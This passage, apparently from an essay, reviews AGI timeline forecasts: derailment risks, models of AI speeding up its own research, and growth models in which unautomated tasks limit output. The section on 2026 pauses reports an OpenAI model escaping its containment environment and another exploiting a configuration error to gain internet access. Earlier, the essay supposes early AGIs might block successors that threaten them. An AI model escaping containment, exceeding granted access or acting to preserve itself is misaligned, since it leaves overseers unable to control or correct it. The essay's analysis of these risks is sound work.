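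The co-authors worry most about a training run that needs 10 to 100 gigawatts in one place, because a single grid would have to supply all that power and its regulators would have to approve it. The computing for a trained AI is easier to spread out, since an AI accountant can run in a data centre on another continent. Power is therefore a more serious problem if AGI needs enormous training runs than if most of the computing goes into everyday work.

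### How the paper estimates interruptions

The co-authors base some of the five interruption factors on forecasts and history, and guess the others.

| Interruption | Chance of avoiding delay past 2043 | How the co-authors reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Human regulation | 70% | A guess, after examples of technologies that societies restricted |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 90% | A guess |
| War | 70% | 40% chance of a severe war, 75% chance that it delays AGI too long |
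| Pandemics | 90% | 95% for natural ones, 95% for engineered ones |
| Economic depression | 95% | 10% chance of a depression, half of them severe enough |

As precedents for regulation, the co-authors cite nuclear power since the 1970s, human cloning since the 1990s and the editing of human embryos since about 2017, all of which people could have taken further but chose not to. They expect the pressure to regulate AI to rise "massively" as AGI approaches, because people will fear for their jobs and governments will see a threat to national security. They still think people will probably let AI continue because of its benefits. Their 90% estimate for the next factor allows for the possibility that early AGIs will warn people to slow down, or try to prevent the development of successors that might threaten them.

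Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also think AGI makes war more likely. A government that sees a rival about to automate its economy may expect to lose its export markets and military power, and attack while it still can. Before accounting for this effect, they lean towards a 30% chance of a Chinese attack on Taiwan and a 10% chance of a global war. Including it, they settle on 40% for a severe war of any kind. Taiwan matters because it had 92% of the world's most advanced chip production in 2019, and TSMC's chairman has said that an invasion would leave the company's factories unable to operate.

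The Taiwan figure rests on a forecast that doesn't measure the danger to chip production very well. Six experienced forecasters gave a 14% chance that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people within five years, which the co-authors extend to 36% over fifteen. A clash at sea could kill that many people without stopping any factory, and exports could stop because of a blockade in which nobody died.

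It is still unclear how much new factories will reduce that danger. TSMC is expanding in Arizona, Japan and Germany, which supports Ngo's argument that a world with far more chip factories would depend less on Taiwan. But according to Borecraft, TSMC's first 2-nanometre factories are in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, in Taiwan, so a war in the next few years would still disrupt the supply of the newest chips most.

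For natural pandemics, the co-authors start from a study that implies a 1% yearly chance of one as bad as the 1918 influenza, or 18% over twenty years. They cut this to a 5% chance of a delay past the deadline, since vaccines or good timing might limit the damage. For engineered pandemics, the forecasts they collected suggest a 2% to 6% chance of a severe one, and they choose 5% for a delay because better biotechnology would help attackers too. They worry about a depression because American patent applications fell by over 40% in the 1930s and did not recover until the 1960s.

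### The same risks over fewer years

The 38% covers a period of about twenty years, and wars and pandemics have less time to happen if AGI comes sooner. If the combined risk is the same every year, the chance of avoiding all five interruptions depends on the length of the wait:

| Years until transformative AGI | Chance of no derailment |
|---|---|
| 5 | 78% |
| 10 | 61% |
| 15 | 48% |
| 20 | 38% |

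Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede this and tell readers who expect transformative AGI within five or ten years to lower their estimates of the derailment risks substantially. A reader who gives the first five steps a 50% chance of succeeding within five years should therefore end up with about 39% overall, rather than the 19% from the published factors.

Spreading the risks of derailment evenly over time may understate them if AGI arrives early. If the approach of AGI provokes regulation, an early arrival doesn't avoid it. If the risks from regulation and from AI itself stay the same however soon AGI comes, and only the risks of war, pandemic and depression shrink with a shorter wait, the chance of no derailment over five years is 55%. It would be lower if AGI also provokes wars, as the co-authors believe.

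The table also doesn't account for projects that would finish early enough to absorb a delay. For example, an AGI project that would have finished in 2031 could lose a decade to a war and still meet the 2043 deadline.

### Pauses in 2026

In 2026 AI companies began deliberately slowing their own work. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped the environment meant to contain it. In September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

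On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay, saying the company had put off the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January (UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026)). He wanted stronger safeguards first and said he would extend the delay if they weren't ready. No incident had forced the decision. Smaller research projects continued, and he expected them to make up for part of the lost time.

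No delay in 2026 came close to what the 2043 forecast requires. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect that, without delays, transformative AGI would arrive in the last five years before the deadline. If every date in that period is equally likely, a six-week delay pushes about 2% of the cases past the deadline, a one-year delay 20%, and a three-year delay 60%. Their 30% risk from regulation is equivalent to a certain delay of eighteen months, or an even chance of a three-year one. The pauses also applied to one company at a time, so its rivals could keep training, and TSMC kept building factories throughout.

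Short delays could add up if a law imposed them repeatedly. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend, before a company could use a much stronger new model to help develop the next one. If each of ten successive models delayed the next by 90 days, the total delay would be about two and a half years, enough to push half of those late cases past 2043. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

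It is much less clear whether governments will pass such a law. Amodei says voluntary measures are not enough, and OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which they would raise as safety methods improve. UA.News reports that President Trump was sceptical of the calls to slow down. An agreement between companies to slow down might break competition law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

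Allyn-Feuer and Sanders correctly predicted that more capable AI would bring more pressure for regulation, partly from fear of catastrophe. By September 2026 that fear had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). A 30% chance that regulation eventually causes a delay of several years is still reasonable. But 30% is much too high for the chance that regulation delays AGI past 2043 if it would otherwise arrive around 2030, because that would require a thirteen-year delay.

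## Whether AI speeds up its own development

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do not expect AI to speed up its own development dramatically before it is transformative, and most other late forecasts make the same assumption. If this assumption is wrong, forecasts that extend the past pace of research will give dates that are too late.

### Technologies that helped to improve themselves

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue mainly from history. Earlier technologies helped people improve or produce more of the same technology, but this feedback was too weak to cause runaway growth. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine coal and build more steam engines, yet British output per person never grew by more than 1% a year in the 18th century. Engineers design better chips with software that runs on chips, but the number of transistors on a chip did not jump when that software appeared. Electricity made generating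 equipment cheaper to manufacture, and printed books spread the knowledge needed to print more books. People also took decades to make full use of each technology. Factory owners, for example, first used electric motors simply to replace steam engines, and only later redesigned their factories around the motors.

They expect early AGI to follow the same pattern. The world already has many millions of smart people, and only a tiny fraction of them work on AI or chips, so they infer that research lacks money rather than smart people. Physical experiments also take time, and even a brilliant chip design needs a factory to make it.

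A weakness of the historical comparison is that AI can do some of the research needed to improve AI. Steam engines could make fuel cheaper, but people still had to do the research to design better engines. The argument about money is also weaker, because a fixed budget pays for far more research if researchers become much cheaper.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that AGI that is superhuman or cheaper than people "could wildly accelerate R&D", but say transformative AGI would already have arrived by then. Their definition doesn't imply this. An AI that did excellent research for $5 an hour but couldn't repair a roof would not meet the definition, but could still speed up research on robots and chips.

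### Erdil's case for about twenty years

Erdil bases his median of about twenty years from April 2025 partly on when AI revenue will match the earnings of the workers it would replace. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs they could do from home. He scales this up to $30 trillion for the world economy, then lowers it to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

He uses Nvidia's revenue to track the growth of the AI industry. Customers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024, so spending would have to double between seven and eight times to reach $20 trillion. If it doubled every year, AI would automate all remote work by 2032 or 2033. But since early 2023 Nvidia's annual revenue had been rising by a steady $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years.

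Erdil rejects the second figure as far too pessimistic and chooses a path in between, where the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. His precedent is the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. A slowdown of this kind has a large effect. If the first doubling takes one year, the second takes 1.4 years, the third takes 2, and all seven take 26. (This rounded version gives a later date than Erdil's own median, so it is only a guide to the size of the effect.)

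The slowdown has not happened so far. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026, to about $430 billion a year. The remaining five and a half doublings would take until 2032 at one a year, or until about 2041 if Erdil's 30% slowdown began now. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum repost of the essay objected that Nvidia's sales measure spending on AI rather than the work AI does. Fast sales growth may therefore be weaker evidence of coming automation than it looks.

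Erdil also compares AI with all human brains, because he expects AI to need at least as much inference computing at first as the people it replaces. He estimates that all human brains together perform about 10²⁵ FLOP/s, roughly 2,500 times as much as all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024. In twenty years, if prices keep falling at their present rate, $10 trillion a year would buy ten times the computing of all human brains. But if the world's AI computing kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would match all human brains by early 2033.

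Erdil thinks the speed of computers at tasks they do well misleads many people into expecting AI to need much less computing than a brain. He cites Moravec's paradox: tasks that are easy for people can be very hard for machines, and vice versa. Evolution had little reason to make brains good at arithmetic, so computers beat them at it by a factor of billions. Computers are only about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at research tasks that take many steps. If this pattern continues, machines will have the smallest advantage in the last jobs they learn. Erdil adds that in early 2025 AI earned only about $10,000 a year for each H100's worth of computing, close to the world's average output per person, and that this figure had not risen since the launch of ChatGPT.

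Erdil's 30% chance of full automation within ten years would be higher if he expected a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing many more chips. He has three objections to that idea:

- A researcher's job is messier than writing code and interpreting results, so it may be no easier to automate than other remote work.
- Research needs experiments and data as well as thinking, and these would soon run short.
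- Many software improvements only work in very large models, so researchers need more computing to find them and to benefit from them.

He calls these arguments "not very strong" and gives about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress speeds up tenfold for at least a few months while the world's computing no more than doubles. He also says a software-only singularity is about as likely as not if his arguments are wrong, which implies about a 20% chance that they are. He expects runaway growth eventually, but only after AI has automated much of the economy and the profits pay for more chips, data and factories.

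### When progress feeds on itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out conditions under which AI progress would keep accelerating. Their starting point is a standard model of research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A halves the computing needed for a given level of ability. Let R be research effort. Then, leaving out a constant:

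growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ describes how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If effort grows steadily, software efficiency ends up growing r times as fast, where r = λ/β is the return to research. If r is 2, each doubling of effort brings two doublings of efficiency.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles whenever A does. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. The table shows an example of each case, with λ set to 1 and a first doubling that takes one year.

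| | r = 2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 2 years |
| Fourth doubling | 4 months | 8 years |
| All ten doublings, a thousandfold gain | 3.3 years | About 1,000 years |

Full automation of research is therefore not enough to cause runaway progress. In the right-hand column, AI does all the research, yet each advance still takes twice as long as the one before.

### Why more researchers may also need more computers

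AI researchers also need computing for experiments. Josh You (2025), whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. How much this limits progress depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing. A common formula for combining L researchers with E units of experimental computing is:

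R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). Starting with one unit of each, this is what happens to research effort when the number of researchers rises but computing does not:

| Elasticity | 10 times as many researchers | 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |

With an elasticity below 1, there is a ceiling. At 0.5, even unlimited researchers could only double the research effort.

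This can stop an acceleration that has already begun. Suppose r is 3 and a 1% increase in AI researchers raises research effort by half a percent. The strength of the loop is then 3 × ½, or 1.5, which is above the threshold of 1. With an elasticity of 1, it stays at 1.5 and progress keeps accelerating. With an elasticity of 0.5, it falls to 1 once the number of AI researchers has doubled, and to 0.6 once it has doubled again. Software would keep improving, but more and more slowly.

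Nobody has a reliable estimate of this elasticity. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to infer it from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative cost of staff and computing. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive. A major uncertainty is whether experiments have to grow along with the models. If they do, efficient software won't do much to relieve the shortage of computing, which would support Erdil's third objection. Companies could learn more by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing, or by asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the computing.

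In practice the number of computers grows, because better AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. This loop is already operating and can relieve the bottleneck, though more slowly than software can improve. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) warns that the cost of sustaining progress could become a major bottleneck if progress relies solely on scaling.

### How strong the loop is

Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) and Eth and Davidson at Forethought (2025) have each used historical data to estimate how existing software affects the pace of further improvement. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both found that better software doesn't make further improvements easy enough for progress to accelerate by itself. Runaway progress would require another feedback loop, such as AI doing the research.

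Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of that extra loop by multiplying three numbers:

- **The return to research.** Software efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year, so they set r at 1.
- **The effect of software on ability.** They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The number is 6.5, which means that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
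- **The effect of ability on research.** This is how much more productive AI research becomes with each extra point on the index.

For the product to exceed 1, each point has to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Engineers' reported gains suggest that each point has raised it by about 9% since the launch of coding agents (AI systems that write and test code with little help). The loop's strength is therefore about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but has been getting stronger.

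This conclusion depends heavily on how fast software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates, and the last two columns below show the results of their formula for each, with research inputs still growing threefold a year.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What it covers | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 0.4 | 42% |
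| 2.5-fold | Initial training at the frontier | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Initial training (their choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate, from Ho (2026), is right, the observed 9% is already above the threshold. But research inputs may also be growing more than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. If total research effort were growing fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, each point would need to bring a gain of about 23%.

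In a note on the work, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The two co-authors who wrote the note don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even a loop below the threshold of 1 can make AGI arrive much sooner. If staff and computing keep growing, a loop of strength s eventually multiplies the growth rate of software by 1/(1 − s). At a strength of 0.6, software progresses about 2.5 times as fast. This figure follows from the same model, but Cunningham and colleagues do not give it. The sceptical case therefore depends on the loop's strength being well below 1.

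The loop could also speed up only some kinds of progress. AI may become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, without becoming much better at jobs where success is harder to judge. AI may also run out of easy gains. If a piece of software already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help pick apples, because many observers think the agents have so far found only the low-hanging fruit.

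### What AI companies measured in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing code by hand to copying short pieces from chatbots, and then to using agents that write and edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding agent. Each engineer also adds about eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

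Producing eight times as much code speeds up research by less than eight times, because coding is only part of the work. If coding takes half of a research project's time and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster. Productivity estimates are much lower than the code figures. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold, and Anthropic staff reported about fourfold with a newer model. Both estimates are self-reported, and an earlier METR experiment found that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

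In September Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, mostly because of AI. This estimate is the strongest evidence so far against the assumption behind the late forecasts. But a loop of strength 0.6 could eventually produce about the same speedup, so the estimate does not show that progress has become self-sustaining.

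OpenAI's spending on AI research agents has grown faster than the agents' independence. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduces a company chart showing that the median researcher's coding agents cost close to nothing per day in February 2026, about $150 in June and about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, one researcher's agents would cost about $150,000 over 250 working days, so the company was willing to pay for more research labour. Yet Help Net Security reported in September that people had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

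Naam's sceptical reading of OpenAI's data on task length may be consistent with METR's estimate. Agents could save researchers a lot of time on short tasks, and so speed up research, while still failing at long ones. Erdil's forecast depends more on the long tasks, because AI can't replace a remote worker until it can do them.

### AI that is faster and smarter than people

Critics of Erdil object that AIs much faster and smarter than any human play almost no part in his forecast. He compares the total computing power of AI with that of human brains, as if the first AI workers would be roughly average people. But companies can already pay more to run a model at ten times its usual speed. They would probably use their fastest and best models first where they are most valuable, such as in AI research, long before they had enough computing power to replace every office worker. By the time AI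 could do all remote work, it might already be far better than people at research.

One of these critics imagines a world where the smartest person is only as clever as today's median person and everyone thinks 50 times more slowly. Technology would surely advance much more slowly there, so it seems odd to deny that thinking 50 times faster would speed up progress.

The formula for research effort shows how both could be true. With an elasticity of 0.5 and computing held fixed, making researchers 50 times slower cuts research effort by a factor of about 25, but making them 50 times faster only doubles it. The critics answer that it would be a strange coincidence if today's companies had just about as many researchers as their computers could support. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks extra researchers would be useless, but in the formula the benefit of adding researchers shrinks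 gradually, with no sudden cut-off. The dispute therefore depends on the elasticity, which nobody has measured well. Smarter researchers could also help in a way that faster ones don't, by choosing better experiments and learning more from each one.

### How the assumption changes the date

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* allows for AI to speed up its own development. Its first stage extends METR's trend in the length of software tasks until AI can do all the coding at a leading AI company. In the second stage, AI develops "research taste", the ability to choose good directions, select experiments and learn from the results. Once its taste matches that of the best human researcher, AI can do all AI research, and the third stage models how AI improves from there. Faster coding helps less as experiments use up the available computing power, but better taste gets more progress out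 of each experiment.

In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, with the median settings of December 2025, improvements in research taste alone are too weak to sustain acceleration, and each doubling of AI's effect on research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling is faster than the one before. Growth in computing and further automation of coding add to progress in both cases.

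The assumption has a large effect on the dates. In an earlier version of the model, from April 2025, the forecast date for a superhuman coder, an AI that could greatly outperform a company's best programmers, was January 2027. In the December version, it was December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help before that point, partly because the earlier version had left out the growing difficulty of software research. Another year came from including the computing needed for experiments. The rest came from assuming slower growth in staff and computing, and from other changes to the inputs.

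The early dates also depend on the assumption that the length of tasks AI can manage will grow faster than exponentially. Without that assumption, Kokotajlo's date for full coding automation moved from 2029 to 2034.

Erdil's forecast depends heavily on whether AI speeds up its own development. Suppose AI needs twenty more years of progress at today's pace before it can do all remote work. If AI makes research five times faster after the first five years, the remaining fifteen years of progress take three, and the wait is eight years instead of twenty.

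Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast would change less. If AI research were certain to produce the algorithms and fast learning that AGI needs, and AGI needed a thousandth of the computing they expected, running costs would have a 46% chance of falling far enough. The probability of transformative AGI by 2043 would then rise from 0.4% to about 5%. To raise it much further, AI would also have to speed up the production of robots, chips and electricity, or arrive early enough to leave more time to produce them.

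## Growth models in which unautomated tasks limit output

AI that can do every job done at a computer might still leave the economy growing at close to its usual rate. Production needs many different tasks, and a surplus of some does not make up for a shortage of others. A hospital with free and perfect diagnosis still needs nurses to turn its patients. If most of the economy works this way, capable AI could arrive soon, but growth above Davidson's threshold of 30% a year could come decades later or never.

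### How scarce tasks limit output

Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. The elasticity, σ, says how easily one task can replace another, just as it did for researchers and computers. If an economy needs several equally important tasks and produces the amounts Y₁, Y₂ and so on, total output is:

Y = (average of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

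With an elasticity of 0.5, this becomes much simpler:

1/Y = average of 1/Yᵢ

Suppose there are ten tasks, with one worker producing one unit of each, so total output is 1. AI then does nine of the tasks for free, in unlimited amounts. The terms for those tasks fall to zero, the average falls from 1 to 0.1, and output rises to 10. Output can't rise further, however good AI becomes at those nine tasks, because their terms are already zero.

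This assumes the nine displaced workers stay idle. If they all move to the last task and do it equally well, its output rises tenfold and total output reaches 100. The table gives the limits for other cases.

| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.5, workers stay idle | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay idle | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
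| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7.2 times | 720 times |

These limits apply to the level of output, so an economy could grow very fast before reaching them. A hundredfold increase spread over 30 years is growth of 17% a year. Even this model allows nearly 18 years of explosive growth at 30% a year before output reaches the limit. To keep growing after that, the economy would have to automate more of the remaining tasks, or people would have to get better at them.

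### Nordhaus's tests

The Nobel laureate William Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs of accelerating growth in American data. His model has two inputs. One is "information capital", meaning computers and software, whose productivity rises quickly. The other is labour, which stands for everything else and grows slowly. If α is capital's share of income, then:

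growth of output = α × (growth of capital's productivity + growth of capital) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1, capital's share of income, α, rises towards 1 as capital improves. The economy then consists almost entirely of machines that produce more machines, and growth keeps accelerating. If the elasticity is below 1, α falls towards zero and labour limits growth. Even with an elasticity above 1, explosive growth can take a long time to arrive, about 70 years if the elasticity is 1.25 and productivity rises by 10% a year.

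Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year and tested seven signs that it was approaching.

| Sign | What he found in US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend more of their money on goods that are getting cheaper | They spend slightly less, which costs about 0.1 points of growth a year | Fail |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014 and drifted down | Fail |
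| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year after 2000 | Pass, but about 2100 |
| Capital goods get cheaper at a faster rate, relative to wages | The fall slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% | Fail |
| Capital grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | Fail |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Software's share rose from 0.7% in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012 | Pass, but over 100 years away |
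| Wages grow faster | Growth slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% | Fail |

The date of 2100, give or take 20 years, assumes that capital's share of income keeps rising at its pace since 2000. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% when that share reaches 80%, which at that pace would take until the end of the century. But his model predicts acceleration, so a linear extrapolation is an odd way to date it.

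The model also leaves out the main reason people expect a singularity, which is AI that speeds up research. As Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* notes, growth accelerates in the model even though the rate of innovation never changes. Such AI could change these trends quickly after decades in which they barely moved. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter accepted the tests as evidence against an early date and said that economic arguments alone would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%. The commenter also doubted the method, because Nordhaus used a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions about technological change.

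Nordhaus's published version (2021) used a partly different list of signs, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates some of them every month. In July 2026, the lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* followed 12 indicators, including three of Nordhaus's. It rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

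The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, which closely match the two tests that passed in 2015. The indicators for growth in output and productivity were neutral. The lab compares recent data with the level of each trend in 2010, so a share can count as strong evidence even if it has only kept rising at its old pace. The lab describes both shares as continuing their historical trend.

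The lab dropped Nordhaus's test of the ratio of capital to output. Machines might accumulate before automation raises output much, but later each machine would produce more, so the ratio could move in either direction. This was one of the five tests that failed in Nordhaus's analysis, and its failure is therefore weak evidence.

### Seventy years of automation

Nordhaus's model has a single elasticity of substitution between machines and people. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) instead assume that a machine can fully replace a person within any one task, but that tasks substitute poorly for one another, with an elasticity of 0.3. The tasks people still do are "weak links" that limit output, but a low elasticity no longer rules out explosive growth, because machines may eventually take over every task.

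Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti first apply the model to the past. A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because the machine improves faster than the worker would have. They estimate that in American private business since 1950, machines improved at their tasks by at least 3.6 percentage points a year more than people did at theirs. The share of tasks done by machines rose from about a third to 81%. If automation had stopped in 1950, with machines still improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

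To produce these estimates, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them in each decade. They call this a "heroic measurement". If automation happened half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the lower bound on the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The paper is a draft, so its numbers may change.

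They then ask what happens if AI becomes infinitely productive at part of today's work. The increase in output is:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of GDP now spent on that work. Software is about 2% of GDP, so making it free and unlimited raises output by less than 1%. Cognitive work is about a third of GDP on their assumption, and automating all of it raises output by less than 20%. With an elasticity of 0.5 the gain is 50%, and with 0.75 output more than triples.

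The figure of less than 20% can easily mislead because it assumes that displaced office workers do nothing. If they make up half the workforce and all take other jobs, which they do as well as the people already there, the gain is about 48%. If investment also rises until capital has grown in line with output, output reaches about 2.7 times its original level. Both figures are new calculations from the same model. The second result is still far from explosive, but it would be a very large change. The real gain would depend on how many office workers could become good at other jobs, such as electrical work.

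### Two simulated futures

In the full model, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. Jones and Tonetti run the model under two scenarios. In one, AI continues the average pattern of past automation. In the other, machines throughout the economy start improving as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | AI like past automation | AI like the computer industry |
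|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement of machines beyond that of people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Explosive growth | After 2100, if ever | Before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the slow case, people in 2060 are only 13% richer than they would be with constant growth. What happens to the last few tasks makes no visible difference for 75 years, but a large difference after that. If machines can never do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. If the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, growth slowly approaches 19% a year. This last result is fragile because the model's feedback strength is 0.95, and growth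 explodes at anything above 1.

In the fast case the feedback has a strength of about 2, but the explosion still takes decades because some tasks need people until late in the process. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones adds that weak links may bring the dangers of AI forward even as they delay its benefits, since breaking one link can do great damage, so slow growth would not mean that AI was safe.

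The two cases give dates more than forty years apart and differ mainly in how fast machines improve. Neither fits AI in 2026 very well. The slow case assumes AI is no better at taking over tasks than the tractor or the spreadsheet. The fast case starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the rate at which the American economy has grown, so its dates are probably somewhat early even if everything else is right.

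### A ten-year estimate

Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is probably the best-known low figure for AI's effect on the economy. He multiplies the share of economic activity in tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks:

4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

That is the total increase in productivity over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his choices and got 0.7 points a year, ten times as much.

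The estimate covers the ten years to about 2034, so it has no direct bearing on 2043 or 2050. It is small mainly because Acemoglu expected firms to find AI profitable for few tasks within the decade. If AI affected half of all economic activity, with the same saving, the estimate would be about 7%. The multiplication also works only for modest changes, since it assumes people keep doing the same mix of work as some of it gets cheaper.

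### Disputed inputs

Jones and Tonetti take their elasticity from studies of how firms have substituted machines for workers. The average in a review of these studies is 0.3, and the estimates in two recent papers are 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Since firms in those studies could also automate new tasks, Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks. But nobody has observed an economy in which most work suddenly became free. People might then reorganise production around whatever was cheap, for example by designing buildings that robots can wire easily, and past data would show little of this.

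The best reply is that computers' share of American income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The cost of computing has fallen enormously, and with an elasticity below 1, its share of income should fall too. The trend may be turning, though. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that computing and similar equipment has recovered to a share of business equipment last seen in the early 2000s, although this measures the equipment's value, not the income it earns.

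The models also keep the list of tasks fixed, which leaves out new tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's version, every task has always existed and only the method changes. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a satellite-guided tractor. In many growth models new products raise output, but if every task is essential, each new task is another possible weak link. Jones and Tonetti tried a version in which new products need new tasks and say many of its predictions were the same.

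Physical work matters more than cognitive work for the date of transformative AI. Their examples of tasks that people may keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building, calming a patient with dementia at night, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport. Good robots could take over the wiring but might never replace athletes, because spectators want to watch people. The calculation for cognitive work leaves out robots, so it is a reasonable guide to an economy with excellent AI and poor robots, but a bad one if AI soon makes robots good too.

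Weak links also give no extra reason to doubt transformative AGI as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define it. Their definition requires AI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, so almost all the weak links would be gone by the time it arrived. Economists' doubts matter much more for predictions that AI confined to computers will transform the economy.

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. It cites Jones and Tonetti's results, in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) discusses a version whose fastest scenario has growth of 13% by 2040. It expects at least 30% by then, on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.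 It accepts the basic idea of weak links but disputes how long they will last.

### When machines can do everything

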